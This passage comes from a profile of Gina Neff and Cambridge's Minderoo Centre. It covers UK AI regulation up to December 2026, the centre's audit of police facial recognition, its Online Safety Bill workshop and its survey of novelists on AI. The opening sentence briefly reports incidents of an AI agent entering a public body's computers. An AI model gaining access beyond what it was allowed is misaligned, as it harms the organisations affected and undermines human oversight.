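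The incidents make it harder to separate future catastrophes from the "here and now" that Neff emphasised in 2023. An AI agent entering a public body's computers is a present harm, and her question about liability applies to it directly. Her proposed provisions are less suitable, because she did not ask for testing before release, compulsory reporting of incidents or a power to halt a model. Mökander and Birtwistle gave Parliament more help on this subject. Mökander had supported a narrow bill on the safety of frontier models, and Birtwistle had objected that developers were deciding for themselves whether to release unsafe models.

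### UK law in December 2026

The UK still has no AI act. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Andy Burnham, who has since replaced Starmer as prime minister, has not yet introduced it. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 12 October he also promised, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), to "legislate wherever necessary". The government said then that it was considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Soon afterwards it proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking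 powers over foreign AI firms*.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs from three parties, wanted much more. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. Most concern frontier models, such as the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to stop a release. But the MPs also found that people harmed by AI lacked adequate means of redress, and suggested a set of digital rights with protections and remedies. This is close to what Neff had asked for 17 months earlier, and it shows that Parliament could deal with everyday harms and frontier risks together.

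Ministers want to use the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree common safeguards with other countries before they introduce a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of frontier models, saying that British rules could restrict access to technology developed overseas (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026).

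Reynolds's objection to testing is serious, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models and could release them in Britain late or not at all. Ritchie replies that a regulator would not have to block models and would give Britain something to bargain with. He adds that the US government had already cut off foreign users from one of Anthropic's models, so avoiding regulation does not guarantee access. Reynolds's objection might also apply to Birtwistle's plan to make developers responsible for harm. It is much weaker against the protections Neff wanted for people subject to automated decisions, because requiring a British shop to tell job applicants that software rejected them gives an American company little reason to withhold its next model.

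## The centre's work and public profile under her direction

Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow at the centre with a computer science degree from Stanford, spent a year writing a test of how police in England and Wales use facial recognition. Radiya-Dixit asked who should answer for failing police cameras more than two years before Neff asked the same about AI systems. Neff supervised her, and a Rotary Foundation scholarship paid for the fellowship.

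### The facial recognition audit

Facial recognition software compares a picture of someone's face with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police want to find. In live use, cameras scan everyone who walks past and the software alerts officers to a likely match.

Radiya-Dixit collected standards from UK legislation, court judgments and the Information Commissioner's recommendations. She then took comments from more than 30 stakeholders in universities, government, campaign groups and the police. The result was a scorecard in four sections, which she presented on 27 October 2022 at the launch recorded in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022):

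- whether a force can show that it complies with human rights, data protection and equality law
- how accurate the software is, including for people of colour, and how carefully the force uses it
- how officers are trained, how they check a match, and what happens when someone is harmed
- whether independent experts, campaign groups and the communities most affected have any oversight.

She designed it for regulators, policymakers and campaigners because she thought outsiders would be more impartial than the police. She then tried it on three deployments, all of which failed: South Wales Police's live trials of 2017 to 2019, the Metropolitan Police's live trials of 2016 to 2019, and a phone app that South Wales officers tested from December 2021 to March 2022.

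South Wales Police had used live cameras at a peaceful protest, and its watchlist included people who had been arrested but not convicted. The ethics body overseeing its trials had no independent experts in human rights or data protection. The Met had evaluated its software for racial and gender bias but did not publish the results, or any demographic data on the arrests the software led to. Radiya-Dixit also found no clear way for people harmed by the technology to get redress. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022) supported a ban on police use in publicly accessible spaces.

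The audit is better evidence of secrecy and weak oversight than of discrimination. A force that withholds its bias results fails on transparency whether the results are good or bad. One failure was unsurprising because the Court of Appeal had already ruled the South Wales live trials unlawful.

Fraser Sampson, then the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the audit at the launch but insisted that some use of the technology had to be able to pass it, or it would be a list of unattainable ideals. Radiya-Dixit thought a pass was possible but doubted that any current use came close. Nour Haider of the campaign group Privacy International argued that if police were unlikely to meet the scorecard's many conditions, the law should confine them to narrow uses, such as checking one person's face inside a police station.

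Neff was blunter, telling Tech Monitor that police should stop using live facial recognition because "the risks are far greater than any small benefit". The scorecard alone cannot support that comparison because it does not weigh arrests against intrusions. The article also reported her as saying that all current police uses of live facial recognition had failed, but the two live trials had ended in 2019, and officers used the phone app only after stopping someone.

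The Met replied that its use of facial recognition had a firm legal basis, which the courts had examined, and had led to arrests for serious offences. It was relying on the case South Wales Police had lost, in which the judges accepted that police had a common law power to use the technology but ruled against the way South Wales had used it. The Home Office said facial recognition played a crucial role in tackling knife crime, rape and terrorism, and that police had to use it fairly and proportionately.

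### Facial recognition since the audit

The police soon had a better answer, based on new accuracy tests. According to Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition*, the Met and South Wales Police reaffirmed their plans after the National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by both forces and found substantial improvement at certain settings. The settings matter because the software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert only above a threshold, so it wrongly flags more people when the threshold is low.

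The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy replied in April 2023 that the Met had used a threshold of 0.55 in its ten trial deployments. According to the laboratory's findings, that threshold would have produced worse results for Black people than for white people. The centre complained that the testing came after the deployments. This is a fair complaint about the trials but a weaker objection to the cameras now in use, if police keep to the better settings. Radiya-Dixit and Neff presented the audit that June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

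The High Court has since upheld the Met's 2024 policy on live facial recognition. On 21 April 2026, in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), it rejected a challenge by Thompson, a community worker, and Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met's software had mistaken Thompson for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him in central London and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to the law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The judges found enough constraints on the police to prevent abuse and comply with human rights law, Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* reported. The policy is newer than the trials Radiya-Dixit examined, so the ruling does not contradict her findings,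 but it makes it harder to argue that live facial recognition is unlawful in itself.

Ministers nevertheless decided that the existing rules were too scattered. On 4 November 2026 they promised a law allowing police to use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. They also promised independent testing for bias and a statutory code of practice. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The government had also put £11 million into tripling the number of live facial recognition vans.

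The Home Office now has more evidence of results than the Met offered in 2022. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Met reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the year before. The arrests are hard to reconcile with Neff's statement that the technology had not been shown to be effective. The fall in crime is weaker evidence without figures for similar areas that had no cameras.

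At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. Whether the other 79 stops were worthwhile depends on who should be on a police watchlist, a question Haider raised in 2022.

William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but wanted to know how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The Police Reform Bill, which is expected to contain the new rules, had not reached Parliament when he wrote his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). On 25 November MPs opened an inquiry into police technology (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026).

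The government has moved towards the testing and oversight in Radiya-Dixit's scorecard but rejected the ban her centre supported. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute was already calling for a new law and a regulator for biometric technology, and an independent legal review had found the existing protections unfit for purpose, so ministers were not necessarily following the centre.

### The Online Safety Bill workshop

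In autumn 2021 Damian Collins, the MP who chaired the joint parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill, asked the centre to help run a workshop on "safety by design". The phrase usually means building protections into a product from the start, but the draft bill did not define it.

Neff chaired the two-hour session on Zoom on 13 October 2021, three weeks after the centre announced her appointment. The 32 people listed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Safety by Design Workshop Report* (2021) included:

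| Group | People |
|---|---|
| MPs and peers | 8 |
| Invited speakers from outside organisations | 8 |
| Parliamentary staff and a specialist adviser | 7 |
| Civil servants and staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator | 5 |
| The centre | 4 |

Two of the invited speakers worked for Match Group, which runs dating services, and two for the IEEE, an engineering body that writes technical standards. The others came from a university and groups working against online abuse. None of the largest social media companies took part, so the committee heard little from the businesses the bill would affect most.

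Ann Kristin Glenster, a legal affiliate of the centre, wrote the summary it submitted as evidence. The main difficulty was that the bill did not define harm. A company cannot design a product to prevent harm that the law leaves vague, and a regulator cannot easily prove that the company failed to do so. Glenster also recommended clearer powers for the regulator, clearer age bands for children, product testing before and after launch, and a role for marginalised groups in drafting codes of conduct. Neff repeatedly said that regulators and researchers needed access to data to tell whether a platform was obeying the law.

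Several speakers wanted flexible international standards that could keep up with new products. The centre disagreed in its closing comments, arguing that voters cannot remove the organisations that write such standards and that "flexibility" undermines accountability. It was also wary of requiring companies to prevent every foreseeable harm, because they might protect themselves by deleting lawful speech. This view of regulation was more cautious than Neff's public statements about the technology industry might suggest. The centre and the IEEE later wrote jointly to the committee about technical standards and regulation.

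The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy said in its annual report that the committee had recognised the workshop at the start of its own report and adopted many of the workshop's recommendations. Among these, the centre named clear definitions of harm, clarity about the regulator's powers, and involving marginalised groups in drafting codes, but not Neff's point about data access.

The centre was judging its own success here, and many others were also trying to influence the committee. Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021) noted in *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee* that the committee considered more than 230 written submissions, heard over 50 witnesses and held four roundtables. The workshop probably helped bring these points to the committee's attention, but others could have made the same recommendations, and general calls for clearer definitions appear in almost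 any inquiry into a draft law.

### The report on novelists

Clementine Collett, Neff's co-author on the 2022 report on women's work, later joined the centre as a research fellow. Her report on how generative AI is affecting fiction came out on 20 November 2025 in partnership with the Institute for the Future of Work, where Neff is a board member.

Collett surveyed 332 people between February and May 2025: 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 people who worked in fiction publishing. Nine in ten of the novelists had traditional publishers and the rest published their own books. She also held interviews, focus groups and a forum in Cambridge. The main results appear in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*:

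| Answer | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to replace their fiction writing entirely | 51% | Novelists |
| They know AI developers used their work without permission or payment | 59% | Novelists |
| AI has already reduced their income | 39% | Novelists |
| AI will reduce their future income | 85% | Novelists |
| They use AI in their writing process | 33% | Novelists |
| AI benefits parts of society | 80% | Everyone |
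| Developers should need permission before using a book | 86% | Everyone |

The university's headline about "half of UK novelists" implies more certainty than the survey supports. Even if Collett had picked her 258 novelists at random, the margin of error on the 51% would be about six percentage points, so the true share could be from 45% to 57%. The university did not say in its announcement how she recruited them. If they volunteered, writers worried about AI may have been more likely to answer, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

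The answers about income also need careful reading, because novelists can say whether they are earning less but may not know how much of the loss is due to AI. Some of the lost income came from other work, such as the copywriting or translation that many writers do to support themselves. The median British author earned only £7,000 in 2022, so losing a few such jobs could make it impossible to go on writing novels even if readers still wanted them. The survey is good evidence that replacement by AI is a serious worry in the trade, but it cannot show how many novelists will be replaced.

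The novelists were much less evenly divided in their opposition to the government's copyright plan. Ministers had proposed letting AI companies use published work unless its owner opted out, and 93% of the novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out. Nearly half wanted a writers' union or similar body to handle licences for everyone. A survey can measure preferences about a specific policy like this more reliably than it can predict the future of fiction. The novelists' preferences also matched a position Cambridge academics had already taken. In February 2025, the month the survey opened, the university had publicised the academics' warning that an opt-out system would stifle new talent.

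Sara Lloyd, who leads on AI at the publisher Pan Macmillan, thanked Collett in an open letter to authors, *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, and told them, "We hear your fears and we understand them". The research led to a meeting of 20 writers, publishers, parliamentarians, lawyers and trade unionists on 7 January 2026, which the Institute for the Future of Work describes in *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026).

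### Who gets the publicity

Much of the centre's publicity follows the news. After Andrew Marr interviewed Neff about the Bletchley Park summit, for example, the centre posted a summary on its website. The interview reached Marr's listeners, and the summary gave the centre something to show funders, journalists and other visitors.

In July 2024 the first screen of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's "latest" page listed nine items. Five had Neff's name in the title. Four of these were press releases promoting a CNN article, a podcast, a video about the general election and a talk at the United Nations, and the fifth was a blog post about another of her talks. The other four items, three reports and a blog post about the power of large technology companies, did not have her name in the title. One screen is a small sample, but it suggests that the centre used its director's name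 to publicise her appearances more than its research.

The University of Cambridge presents her differently. In March 2026 its page *Articles about 'Gina Neff'* listed seven articles from 2022 to 2025, none with her name in the headline. Six were about research, policy or funding, including a July 2025 report warning that AI could increase the technology sector's energy use 25-fold. The seventh was an opinion piece on whether democracy could survive AI. The two pages have different purposes, so the difference between them is not evidence that the centre had changed its approach by 2026.

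Press coverage of individual reports also varies in whom it credits and quotes. Tech Monitor attributed the facial recognition audit to Neff and "her team" without mentioning Radiya-Dixit. Biometric Update's *Minimum ethical and legal standards urged for UK facial recognition* credited Radiya-Dixit by name. Collett was more visible in the coverage of her own report. The Bookseller's *Published novelists believe AI will entirely replace authors' work* quoted her on copyright, while The Independent quoted Neff saying that the creative industries were "not expendable collateral damage". The university's announcement had quoted both women, so newspapers could choose between Collett's explanation of her findings and Neff's defence of the industry.

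The centre needed this coverage because its own audience was small at first. In the year to March 2022, its website had about 6,000 users and it drew about 1,000 attendances at more than 20 events. It also tried less academic formats, including a short animated film about how smartphones harm the environment, made by a team led by John Naughton, and a zine of 12 essays on technology and the environment. At the SXSW festival in 2022, Neff joined the Nobel laureate Tawakkol Karman and the Oxford researcher Phil Howard in calling for an international panel on the information environment, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

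### Partners and funders

On 14 June 2023 the University of Cambridge announced that the centre's researchers had joined Responsible AI UK, a £31 million consortium. The money was for the whole consortium, so it gives little indication of the centre's own budget.

The centre's humanitarian work has a lower profile. Margie Cheesman, one of its affiliates, wrote a report on the problems of using Web 3.0 (largely blockchain-based) technologies with at-risk communities. The centre planned to launch it on 21 November 2022. By July 2024 Neff had spoken at the UN Economic and Social Council about new technology in humanitarian assistance. She also leads Cambridge's Humanitarian Action Programme, but it is unclear how much of it the centre runs.

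Minderoo Foundation supports the centre, but other funders paid for two of its best-known projects. Rotary funded Radiya-Dixit's fellowship, and BRAID UK, a responsible AI programme backed by the Arts and Humanities Research Council, funded Collett's project. This makes it less likely that Minderoo determined either project's findings.

The foundation's seat on the centre's advisory board lets it comment on plans, but does not show that it has chosen topics or changed conclusions. A funder can also affect research by choosing people who already share its views. Minderoo and Neff agreed on the problem before most of the centre's research had begun. Minderoo set up its network of centres to "re-balance power in a networked world", and Neff arrived in Cambridge saying that technology companies had too much power.

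The centre's work on police cameras and novels also has little to do with the iron ore business that made the Forrests rich. Another project it planned in 2022, on the environmental and social harms of data centres and their supporting infrastructure, would be a harder test of its independence.
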